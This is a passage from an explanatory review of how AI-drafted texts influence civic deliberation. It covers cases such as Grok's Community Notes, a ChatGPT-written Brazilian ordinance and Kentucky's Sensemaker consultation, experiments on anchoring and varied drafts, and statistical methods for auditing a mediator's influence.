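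The published comparisons mostly concern averages. In Li and Bakker's data, AI notes were longer than human notes (36 words compared with 27), cited Reuters more often (7.7 percent of notes compared with 1.6 percent), and cited posts on X less often (4.2 percent compared with 18.7 percent). A difference in averages doesn't show which set is more varied. To find out, someone would have to compare notes by several AI writers with notes by several people on the same post, in content as well as wording.

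The Community Writer also happens to provide a useful comparison. When both versions of Grok produced an acceptable note, the system normally submitted only one, but on a random 10 percent of posts it could submit both. Researchers could test whether the extra draft changed which claim X displayed, or whether people wrote more notes of their own. Because both drafts come from Grok, the test would probably understate the effect of adding a draft from a source other than Grok.

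### Notes that contributors help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which are closer to group drafting. When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one. Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok selects what to revise. As with the Habermas Machine, people comment on the text but the model does all the rewriting.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 note versions written up to early May, for 10,600 posts. They used language models to classify the suggestions and judge whether Grok had adopted them. Grok adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticized a source and 31 percent of those about editing, but only 1 percent of those expressing a value judgment. Rarely adopting value judgments may be right for a fact-checking note, but in a civic panel, where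 members' objections are often value judgments, it would exclude much of what members had to say.

Raters found the last version of a note more helpful, on average, than the first. Feedback may have improved the notes. But the system is also more likely to replace a note when its ratings are poor, and some notes get poor ratings by bad luck, so their replacements would tend to score better even without useful suggestions. The raters also changed, since only 41 percent of those who rated a first version rated the second.

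X displayed 1.8 percent of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. These rates are weak evidence of the quality of joint drafting. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum for display at ten ratings, so at least half of these notes had almost no chance of being displayed, however good they were. About three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so those posts may also have been harder to write notes for or less visible.

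De and colleagues measured how ratings changed, not how far the text moved from Grok's first draft. Researchers could use the same records to check how often the draft's main claim survives to the last version. Comparing the draft with independent notes on the same posts would be harder, because Grok reads any existing notes before drafting and people who write later may have read Grok's draft.

### The ordinance in Porto Alegre

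In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents to replace a stolen water meter. Councillor Ramiro Rosário later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Jeantet and Savarese report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* that Rosário presented the text without changing it or telling colleagues where it came from.

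The council's drafting office did check the draft. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that a character limit had left the first text incomplete, and that Rosário didn't notice until the office pointed it out. The problem concerned the draft's form rather than what the law should say.

Rosário set the ordinance's direction, since his prompt, quoted in the South China Morning Post, already asked for a law forbidding the charge. ChatGPT expanded the prompt into eight articles and a justification, so any influence the model had would be in those details. A researcher could check whether the provisions that go beyond the prompt remained in the final law, then do the same for details in bills that councillors wrote themselves. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of influence, since few politicians would want to defend billing theft victims.

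Because the other councillors didn't know that ChatGPT had drafted the ordinance, neither trust nor distrust of AI can explain how they voted. Rosário told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fox News, that the proposal would never have reached a vote if its origin had been known. If he is right, disclosure would have mattered more than anything in the text. Testing his claim would require similar bills that other councillors openly drafted with AI, and a single ordinance can't show how often disclosure makes a difference.

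### A public consultation in Kentucky

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, asked residents what they wanted for the county over the next 25 years. People posted ideas on Polis, an online platform, and voted on one another's. *We Asked. You answered* (2025), the resulting report, records 7,890 participants and just over a million votes. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini model, sorted the 3,940 ideas into 12 topics and wrote summaries. A local firm, Innovation Engine, produced the report and marked the AI's summaries with an asterisk.

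Sensemaker ran after voting closed, so its summaries can't have influenced the votes. They could have influenced the report's readers, who included about 100 volunteers in eight planning groups. These groups combined the public feedback with their own ideas to make recommendations. Innovation Engine then condensed these into the nine priorities of the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the BG 2050 initiative presented to the county's government that April.

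The priorities only partly match the AI's list of topics. The first is to tell a consistent story about the region. Storytelling was the subject of one planning group but not one of Sensemaker's 12 topics, although 237 ideas fell under a subtopic on community pride and image. Riverfront development appears in both the report and the plan, and the public-sector network Apolitical says the county asked for federal money on the basis of the consultation. But a human summary would probably have included the riverfront too.

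The report's short summary on equity describes a conversation centered on topics such as a welcoming community and support for immigrants and refugees, and mentions no opposition. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*, on an earlier Polis exercise in the city with over 2,000 participants, had called immigration and LGBTQ rights divisive. Opinion may have shifted between the two exercises, or different people may have taken part. Since the 2025 votes are public, anyone can check how divided residents were on these ideas and whether the summary left out a minority view. They can't check which kinds of residents held any such view, because the organizers stored no demographic data.

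The earlier exercise also found that people mostly wanted to talk about things they agreed on, such as traffic and local services. The AI's summaries therefore probably did not cause the broad agreement in 2025, when more than half the ideas won support from at least 80 percent of those voting on them.

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83 percent of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Apolitical gives the same percentage but describes it as a judgment of the whole exercise, so it may not reflect what residents thought of the AI-generated report itself.

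The planning groups began work before the consultation, so if they kept minutes, researchers could see which priorities appeared only after the volunteers had read the report. Even then, the volunteers might have been responding to the residents' ideas rather than to Gemini's summary of them. To separate the two, someone could have a different model or a person summarize the same votes, and give each version to new groups of residents.

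## Experiments that change who writes first and how many drafts there are

Civic projects rarely give comparable groups different texts, but experimenters can change when and how people use a text. They have asked people to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, made them explain why they accept its suggestions, replaced a single text with several, and used AI to support a lone dissenter. Most of these experiments measured something other than anchoring, so a remedy can look successful without having reduced a draft's influence.

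### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If people record a private opinion before reading the draft, that opinion could compete with the draft as an anchor. It also gives them something to compare the draft with. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An image-recognition system, not a language model, gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw its output along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

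Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings when the radiologists saw its output first, and on 89 percent when they made their own diagnosis first. The gap looks small partly because the AI flagged only 11 percent of findings, and most of the rest were easy to rule out. Radiologists reported 71 percent of the flagged findings in the first group and 65 percent in the second.

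Findings just below and just above the 60 percent cutoff allow a sharper comparison, because the AI was about equally confident in both but marked only those above with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the output at the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the cutoff and 48 percent of those just above it, a difference of 28 points. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent, a difference of 15 points. Committing to a diagnosis first seems to have roughly halved the triangle's effect, which is a direct measurement of anchoring.

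Radiologists who saw the output at the start also agreed with each other more. Their agreement was 0.55, against 0.49 for the others, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with homogenization from a shared source, but people also agree more when a good tool helps them find the right answer.

Diagnosing first took no more time, about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. But radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 5 percent of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and they found its advice less useful than the other group did. Where the right answer was clearest, they did slightly better than the other group when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. A panel member who has already written an opinion might likewise resist both good and slanted arguments in a draft.

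The order may not matter much outside radiology. Fogliato and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments with laypeople. In one, recording a prediction first slightly improved accuracy. In another, it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and in the third the researchers detected no anchoring.

More recent studies measure how strongly people weigh AI advice without comparing the two orders. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means keeping one's own earlier assessment and 1 means adopting the AI's. They moved much more than the radiologists did, so the protection an earlier opinion gives against the AI's influence varies. Anchoring was also stronger under time pressure, unlike in the river-length experiment by Röseler and colleagues.

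Asking panel members for their views before showing them a draft may matter most for those who haven't made up their minds. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent. If panel members behave similarly, a draft could turn undecided people into supporters before anyone has recorded that they were undecided. But the experiment compared advice with no advice, so it doesn't show that asking first would prevent this.

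### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

Writing down an opinion may do little more than rehearse it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could help people examine their views before discussing them in a group. In the United States, 1,173 people completed the experiment in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

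Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot built on Google's Gemma 4 31B, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers then scored the discussions on an established index of discourse quality, whose criteria include giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement.

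Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, while like-minded groups scored about the same in all three conditions.

Gemma both guided the reflection and scored the discussions. People who have just talked with a model might pick up the kinds of points it scores highly, which would inflate their scores. This is less of a worry because Li and colleagues checked the scoring against a Gemini model and against people's judgments of 108 messages, and found it reliable.

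The experiment shows that reflecting with an AI can itself change opinions, but it didn't measure anchoring, because nobody saw a draft. Over the seven minutes, 30 percent of those who talked with the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction, so there was no sign that the chatbot had steered people overall. Still, organizers who want to record what members think before an AI influences them would need to do so before any such conversation.

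Reflecting in writing was cheaper, but people who did it took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video. Members of a Habermas Machine group also write alone before they see a draft.

### Giving a reason before accepting

Friction could also come later, when people decide whether to accept the AI's text. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a data science course draft a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited a made-up theory, recommended irrelevant data, misread a possible result or suggested the wrong structure for a proposal.

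All the students saw a notice that AI can make mistakes. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the others. They accepted 86 percent of the sound ones, compared with 81 percent, but this difference was not significant. So the requirement made students more selective without making them more suspicious of suggestions in general, whereas the radiologists' provisional diagnoses seem to have made them less responsive to both good and bad advice.

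Deciding on suggestions one at a time did not by itself make students much less likely to accept all eight. Of the students who decided this way without giving reasons, 31 percent accepted all eight, compared with 32 percent in a third group that could accept everything with one choice. Of those who had to give reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight.

Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median decision time was almost five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Many of the reasons were superficial, such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", and at least one student gave the same few words for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

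The test measured how often people accepted errors. This is close to anchoring but easier to fix, because a slanted draft may contain no false sentence to correct. The result still fits de Wilde and colleagues' finding that anchors had less effect on groups that expected to justify how they reached a decision. Members of a Habermas Machine group already write critiques, but a member who likes the draft has little to criticize. Asking every member to explain why each main claim should stay would make accepting the draft take some effort too.

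### Drafts from varied personas

If groups become more alike because they all read similar text, varying the text should reduce the similarity. Wan and Kalman tested this with the story-writing task from Doshi and Hauser's study. In the original study, all the AI's plot ideas came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman had a model invent ten personas with randomly combined traits, such as a Caribbean comedy lover who thinks in unexpected directions. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each persona, and writers who asked for ideas got random ones from the pool of 300.

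Both studies measured how similar each story was to the average story in its condition, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points in the original study. In the study with varied personas, it lowered similarity by 0.49 points, but this change was not statistically significant. The two studies differed in a similar way for access to up to five ideas.

The new study had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, and Wan and Kalman put its chance of detecting effects of the size they observed at 55 percent. A sample that small could easily miss a modest rise. But the margin of error on the one-idea estimate is about one point either way, which is just narrow enough to rule out a rise as large as the original one. A bigger problem is that nobody in the new study received ideas from a single shared prompt. The personas may have removed the effect, or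 these writers and this model might not have shown it even without them.

The experiment measured how diverse the texts were, so it can't show whether each writer relied less on the AI. This difference matters for civic panels. Suppose ten panels have the same opinions, and each moves three-tenths of the way toward whatever draft it reads. Giving them ten different drafts would stop them from all leaning the same way, but their conclusions would then differ partly because of which draft they happened to get. The government would see variety that didn't come from the residents. A draft written in an invented persona might also represent nobody on the panel, which isn't a problem for adventure stories.

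### A slate in place of one statement

A group could also receive several statements, each representing some of its members. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe a way to choose such a slate so that every like-minded subgroup of at least $n/k$ members is entitled to a statement, where $n$ is the number of people and $k$ the number of statements. With 100 people and five statements, a subgroup needs 20 members.

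Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a new park for children, 20 want it mainly as a flood basin, and 20 oppose it. A single consensus statement might praise green space and leave out flooding and the opposition. A proportional slate of five statements could have three for the 60 (perhaps with different reasons or priorities), one for the flood-basin group, and one for the opponents.

The procedure builds the slate by searching for the statement and group of 20 people for which the least enthusiastic member's rating is highest. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns those 20 people to it, and repeats the search among the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

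The formal guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of a statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement on the slate that the procedure assigns to that person. The guarantee rules out any slate for which there is a group $S$, a statement $\alpha$ and a rating $\theta$ such that

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

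If all 20 flood-basin residents would rate the same statement 5 or higher out of 6, a slate must give at least one of them a statement they rate 5 or higher.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the condition is met as soon as one of the 20 is well matched. For example, one of them may also love the children's statement, and the procedure may assign that person to it in the first round. The other 19 are then one short of a full group, so their statement may also have to appeal to someone outside the group. A minority that has only 19 members from the start is guaranteed nothing.

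The proof also assumes that the model can write the best possible statement for a group and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put 87 percent of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

In the pilot, the system turned the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy into a slate of five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, with 20 people matched to each. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is good evidence that the slate covered people's views, because they judged the fit themselves. It doesn't show whether reading a slate shifts opinions less than reading a single statement would.

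A slate can still frame the issue through the space it gives each view. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe a population where nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would cover everyone but make opinion look evenly split. Their version of the method sets a word limit for the slate and divides the words in proportion to support, so the majority's statements would take up 90 words of a 100-word slate. The method also allows for imperfect predictions, though its guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow.

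A slate can show a council what residents think, but its main drawback is that a council that has to pass one ordinance still needs somebody to draft it.

### Competing statements

Groups that need one text could let many authors compete to write it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public platform where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agents write opinions for their users, often while the users are away. An agent can propose its own group statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks a winner. A new statement can replace the winner at any time.

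This means no single mediator writes the first draft. But the formal analysis in *Propose or Vote* suggests that competition restrains drafters when their preferences differ, and the agents' preferences may not differ enough. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average cosine similarity of 0.745 with others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit for an interview may already have more distinctive views. A lack of detail in the notes doesn't seem to explain the similarity, because opinions from agents with longer notes were no more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as similar (0.747). Adding more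 authors may therefore add little variety if they are all language models.

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statement better represented each agent's user. Habermolt's statements beat those that one model wrote in a single step 62 percent of the time according to GPT-5.4 mini and 93 percent according to Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges disagreed even more about single-step statements written with instructions to be specific, which won 26 percent of the time with one judge and 87 percent with the other. Because the judges disagreed so much and users did not rate the statements, the test provides only weak evidence of coverage and none about anchoring.

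Both judges found Habermolt's statements vague. On a five-point scale for how readily a policymaker could act on a statement, they gave Habermolt's average scores of 2.2 and 1.5, and gave statements written to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. Users could correct what their agents had written, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. If panel members delegate their drafting to agents, organizers can't count on the members to catch the agents' mistakes.

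### Building fairness into each word

The Habermas Machine's vote takes place only once the candidates are finished. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the model is still writing. They give a language model one member's opinion and treat the probability it assigns to each possible next token as a measure of how well that token suits the member. They do this for every member, then search for the text that is best for whoever it suits least:

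$$\text{score}(X) = \min_i \sum_t \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability according to member $i$'s model, and $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the statement $X$. Suppose the next word could be "build" or "repair". Three members' models give "build" probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05, and give "repair" 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. "Build" has the higher average, but the rule favors "repair" because its minimum is higher. The search compares longer stretches of text as well as single tokens, because a member who dislikes the start of a phrase may accept it once a qualification follows.

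Llama 3.1 8B played every member in three scenarios from the Habermas Machine data. The least satisfied member's model assigned the best search method's statements an average probability of roughly 35 percent per token, compared with about 16 percent for the best of four ordinary samples and 6 percent for the Habermas Machine's original statements. However, the search optimized almost exactly what the test measured, and a different model had written the original statements.

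A more basic problem is that members may not agree with the sentences a model rates as probable for them. Blair and Larson found only a fairly low correlation between these probabilities and people's actual ratings, though it improved when the model saw more of the person's opinion. A platitude can be very probable for everyone. Blair and Larson also prove a fairness guarantee, but it applies to a lottery over many statements, and most groups want a single statement.

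### Helping a lone dissenter speak up

None of these methods helps much if a member is afraid to object. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set up 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The roles were assigned at random, but the juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. In tasks such as choosing a team leader, role instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one.

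Every group made one decision without AI and one with help from GPT-4o. In half the groups, the AI raised a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

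| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Decision process overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments made juniors feel less alone and more satisfied, but the private relay, which the researchers had designed to protect them, made them feel worse. Interviews suggest this was partly because juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas when the AI relayed them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and some disliked its wording.

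According to the paper's abstract, the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each version had only 12 juniors, so even the larger differences in the table need to be replicated.

These are measures of satisfaction and safety. Across the experiment, about 80 percent of decisions matched what the seniors preferred, so juniors could feel better about a process that still went against them. The relay resembles the Habermas Machine's private critiques, although those are harder to ignore than a chat message because they can change the text that everyone votes on. But a member whose objection is left out of the revision may also feel better about the process, as these juniors did.

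### Combinations that remain untested

The best evidence on anchoring comes from individuals reading X-rays, and the best on groups from discussions without a draft. An obvious next step is to have some groups record their opinions before reading a draft and others only afterward, then compare what they endorse. The Habermas Machine can't provide this comparison because its members always write first. Having members justify their views in writing also needs to be tested on slanted but accurate text, with members able to read one another's reasons. Slates still need a comparison between groups that read five statements before deciding and groups that read one, with both versions based on the same opinions.

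The most important gap is that none of the studies reported here randomly varied which of two drafts a real deliberating group read first and then compared the groups' decisions. Varied personas, slates and competing statements all give people more than one text, so somebody or something has to decide which comes first. In the experiment with conflicting anchors, the first anchor had a disproportionate influence. If drafts work the same way, panels that read a proposal of 60 percent for parks and then one of 20 percent would settle on a higher percentage than panels that read them in reverse order. Whoever sets the order would then hold some of the drafter's power, even when the group receives several drafts.

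## How to measure a mediator's influence

An organizer can test an AI mediator's drafts before any group reads them, to see how much they depend on chance, on the instructions and on particular members. Finding out whether groups follow the drafts requires a randomized trial.

### Before use: how different the draft could have been

The simplest test is to have the mediator write many drafts from the same opinions, with everything else held fixed. If the share of a fund proposed for parks ranges from 30 to 55 percent across 50 drafts for one panel, the panel's starting point depends partly on chance.

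The next test is to shuffle the opinions. Five opinions have 120 possible orders, so an auditor would normally try a sample. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses data from a 2023 British experiment whose researchers generated about 20 random orders for each set of opinions. Drafts vary between runs even when the order stays the same, so the auditor has to check whether drafts from different orders differ more than repeated drafts from one order. If they do, the mediator is sensitive to order, like the one Ma tested on news articles.

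The auditor can then change the instructions or the model. Removing one instruction at a time can trace a slant to its source, as it did in the audit of Grok. Switching models shows whether a slant is peculiar to one of them. A slant shared by every model doesn't make any of them neutral, however, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly slant the same way.

### Whose opinion moves the text

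To find out whose opinion a draft depends on, an auditor can remove one member's opinion, have the mediator write new drafts and compare them with the originals. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes this test for individual clauses and calls it "knockout regeneration". For a draft that contains a figure, the calculation is

$$\text{influence of member } i = \text{mean figure with everyone} - \text{mean figure without } i$$

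Suppose five members want to give parks 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and the mediator's drafts propose 44 percent on average. The table compares the mediator's hypothetical results with those of a drafter that averages the five figures.

| Opinion removed | Mean figure in new drafts | Influence | Influence under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 20 | 45 | −1 | −5 |
| Wants 30 | 46 | −2 | −2.5 |
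| Wants 40 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants 50 | 41 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Wants 60 | 34 | 10 | 5 |

The member who wants 60 percent moves the text twice as far as averaging would, while the member who wants 20 percent hardly moves it. Perhaps this is because the first wrote a page and the second a single line. Giving the mediator versions of their statements that are similar in length would test that.

A small measured influence can be noise. If repeated drafts have a standard deviation of 6 points, 50 drafts for each version leave a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the figure of −2 could be chance. The test also misses the influence of members who make the same point. If two members both raise flooding, removing either member's input leaves flooding in the draft, so neither seems to matter. The auditor would have to remove both together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* is a blueprint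 for a system, so it has no results on how well the test works in practice.

### Comparing coverage with chance

Figures leave out members' reasons, so the auditor should also compare coverage of the minority and the majority. Comparing random splits of the members, as Zhu and colleagues did, shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. This check is weak for a small panel. If one of 5 members dissents, there are only five possible splits, so the dissenter would have the lowest coverage one time in five by chance. If 4 of 20 members dissent, there are 4,845 possible splits, enough to tell an unusual gap from an ordinary one.

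A summary can also be compared with randomly chosen responses. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, audited two summaries from Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on AI strategy. The government had used several language models, with human review, to process the responses. Mahajan scored 5,253 responses by their cosine similarity to the closest of the relevant summary's six sentences, then replaced those sentences with six randomly chosen responses and repeated the draw 2,000 times. Average similarity was lower for the official summaries than for the random responses: 0.514 against 0.565 on education, and 0.533 against 0.579 on trust.

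The random responses probably had an advantage, because a whole response covers more than a single sentence does and residents tend to write more like each other than like a policy report. Mahajan offers the baseline as a diagnostic and doesn't suggest publishing random responses instead.

Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By that rule, the summaries excluded 16.9 and 15.3 percent of respondents, but these totals aren't informative because about 16 percent of any bell curve lies that far below its average. The differences between clusters of responses are informative. The exclusion rate was 79 percent in a cluster that criticized educational technology and zero in one about workforce skills. Mahajan concludes that exclusion concentrates among dissenters, but some clusters don't fit that pattern. The rate was under 1 percent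 in a cluster sceptical of AI in education and 50 percent in one that favored transparency and regulation.

Low similarity is also only a reason to check the summary more closely. Mahajan notes that a summary might turn a claim that AI will destroy the teaching profession into "concerns about job displacement", which scores lower but may be a fair generalization.

### A worked audit: questions for experts

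In deliberative polls, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. Whoever picks the questions shapes what everyone hears next, much as a drafter does. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for auditing that choice and applies it to 12 past panels.

Their standard is justified representation (JR), a simpler relative of the guarantee that Fish and colleagues use for slates. Here too, a like-minded group of $n/k$ people has a claim to one of the $k$ places. The audit goes through the questions that participants proposed. For each, it looks for the largest group whose members would all be better served by that question than any of them is by the questions the experts got. Then

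$$\text{JR value} = \frac{\text{size of the largest such group}}{n/k}$$

Lower values are better, and a value above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve a question didn't get one. In one panel, 57 participants got 8 questions, or one for every 7.1 people. The moderator's choice of questions had a value of 0.84, because the largest badly served group had six members.

The researchers couldn't ask past participants how well each question served them, so they estimated it from the embedding similarity between that question and the participant's own. They compared the moderators' choices with random draws, with questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarize the proposals, and with the best possible selection of participants' own questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 slates for each panel from proposals in shuffled order.

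| Source of the questions | JR values across 12 panels | Panels above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| Random draw (average of 100) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.28–0.58 | 0 |
| Best selection of participants' questions | 0.24–0.53 | 0 |

The average GPT-4o slate had a lower value than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 panels, though the difference was negligible in one of those 10. The gap between the third and fourth rows matters more for an audit. In a panel of 293 people, GPT-4o's slates averaged 1.05 and the best scored 0.56, so an organizer who ran the model once could easily have used a slate that failed the test when a much better one was available.

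The last two rows look good partly because the researchers chose those slates by the same score the table reports. Slates of participants' own questions did about as well when De and colleagues rescored them with other embedding models, but no participant has confirmed the scores. Moderators may also have had reasons the score ignores. For example, they may have skipped a question because an expert had already answered it. The audit measures representation, so it can't show whether different questions would have changed anyone's opinion.

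### During use: randomizing the draft

To measure steering, organizers have to assign drafts at random. Some groups would get no draft, some a draft written by a person, and the rest one of several counterfactual drafts from the mediator's pool. The human and machine drafts should propose similar things. Otherwise, a difference in outcomes could come from the content instead of the author. Comparing the counterfactual drafts with each other deprives no group of the normal service, because the mediator could have given any of those drafts to any group in the trial.

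The organizers also need records that most systems don't keep together. Members' private opinions from before and after the deliberation show whether they changed their minds or only accepted a text. A log of edits shows how much of the draft survived. A list of objections, with each objector's note on whether the final text dealt with theirs, shows whose requests the revision dropped.

An auditor should report both the average decision and its spread across groups. In the charity study, the consensus score barely changed while one charity lost up to 5.5 points, so Parisi and colleagues recommend reporting agreement, the decisions themselves, the conversation and participants' impressions separately. The auditor should also measure how far each group moved toward the draft it read, because if half the drafts lean high and half lean low, groups may follow them closely without changing the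 overall average.

### How many groups a trial needs

The members of a group influence one another, so the group is the unit to count. For a paired comparison, in which each group takes part under both conditions, Parisi and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$G = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The first $z$ is 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level. The second is 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.2,

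$$G = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 197$$

(The rounded figures give exactly 196, and the unrounded figures give slightly more.) If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, such a trial could detect a shift of 3 points. With five people per group, it needs 985 participants.

Pairing is awkward for drafts because a group can't read two first drafts on the same question. Each group could discuss a different question under each condition, in random order. Or the auditor could match groups with similar starting opinions and give each member of a pair a different draft, which takes 197 pairs, or 394 groups in total. Without pairing, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the outcome takes about 393 groups in each condition.

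Extra comparisons and dropouts increase the number of groups a study needs to recruit. For their second experiment, Parisi and colleagues planned for two comparisons and an effect of 0.19, for which the formula gives 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups of three, but excluded every group that lost a member and finished with 225.

Homogenization is harder to detect than a shift in the average. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a trial needs about 160 groups in each condition to detect a 20 percent fall in their standard deviation, and about 700 to detect a 10 percent fall.

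### Why one assembly can't audit itself

An assembly of 50 people divides into ten groups of five, and with that many groups even a paired design could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.9 or larger, which is 13 points in the example above. If the whole assembly reads one draft and issues one statement, there is only one outcome and nothing to compare it with.

Pooling results from several assemblies would solve much of this. Twenty such assemblies would supply 200 groups, if all of them randomized drafts in the same way. The auditor would compare drafts within each assembly before combining the results, which keeps differences in topic, country and expert panels from distorting the comparison. A shared platform is the natural place to do this. The platform De and colleagues use has hosted hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries and already includes their audit of questions.

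However, a pooled result is an average over topics. A mediator might have no effect on what groups endorse about parks and a large effect on what they endorse about immigration, and twenty assemblies on twenty different topics couldn't show which topics were affected. To measure the effect on one topic, an organizer needs many groups discussing that topic.

### What to leave to AI judges

An audit on this scale produces thousands of texts. Another language model can score them, but how well it does so depends on the task. *Beyond Polarization* tested a model on labeling the stance of 40 statements from a deliberation. The researchers left out one of four human raters at a time and checked whether the model or that rater came closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons and the human rater in 10, with 114 ties.

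Zhu and colleagues found that models do much worse at predicting whether a particular person will feel represented. This is harder than labeling a statement's stance, because the stance is in the text, while the model has to guess a person's reaction from one short opinion. An auditor could therefore let a model label positions but should ask members themselves whether they feel represented.

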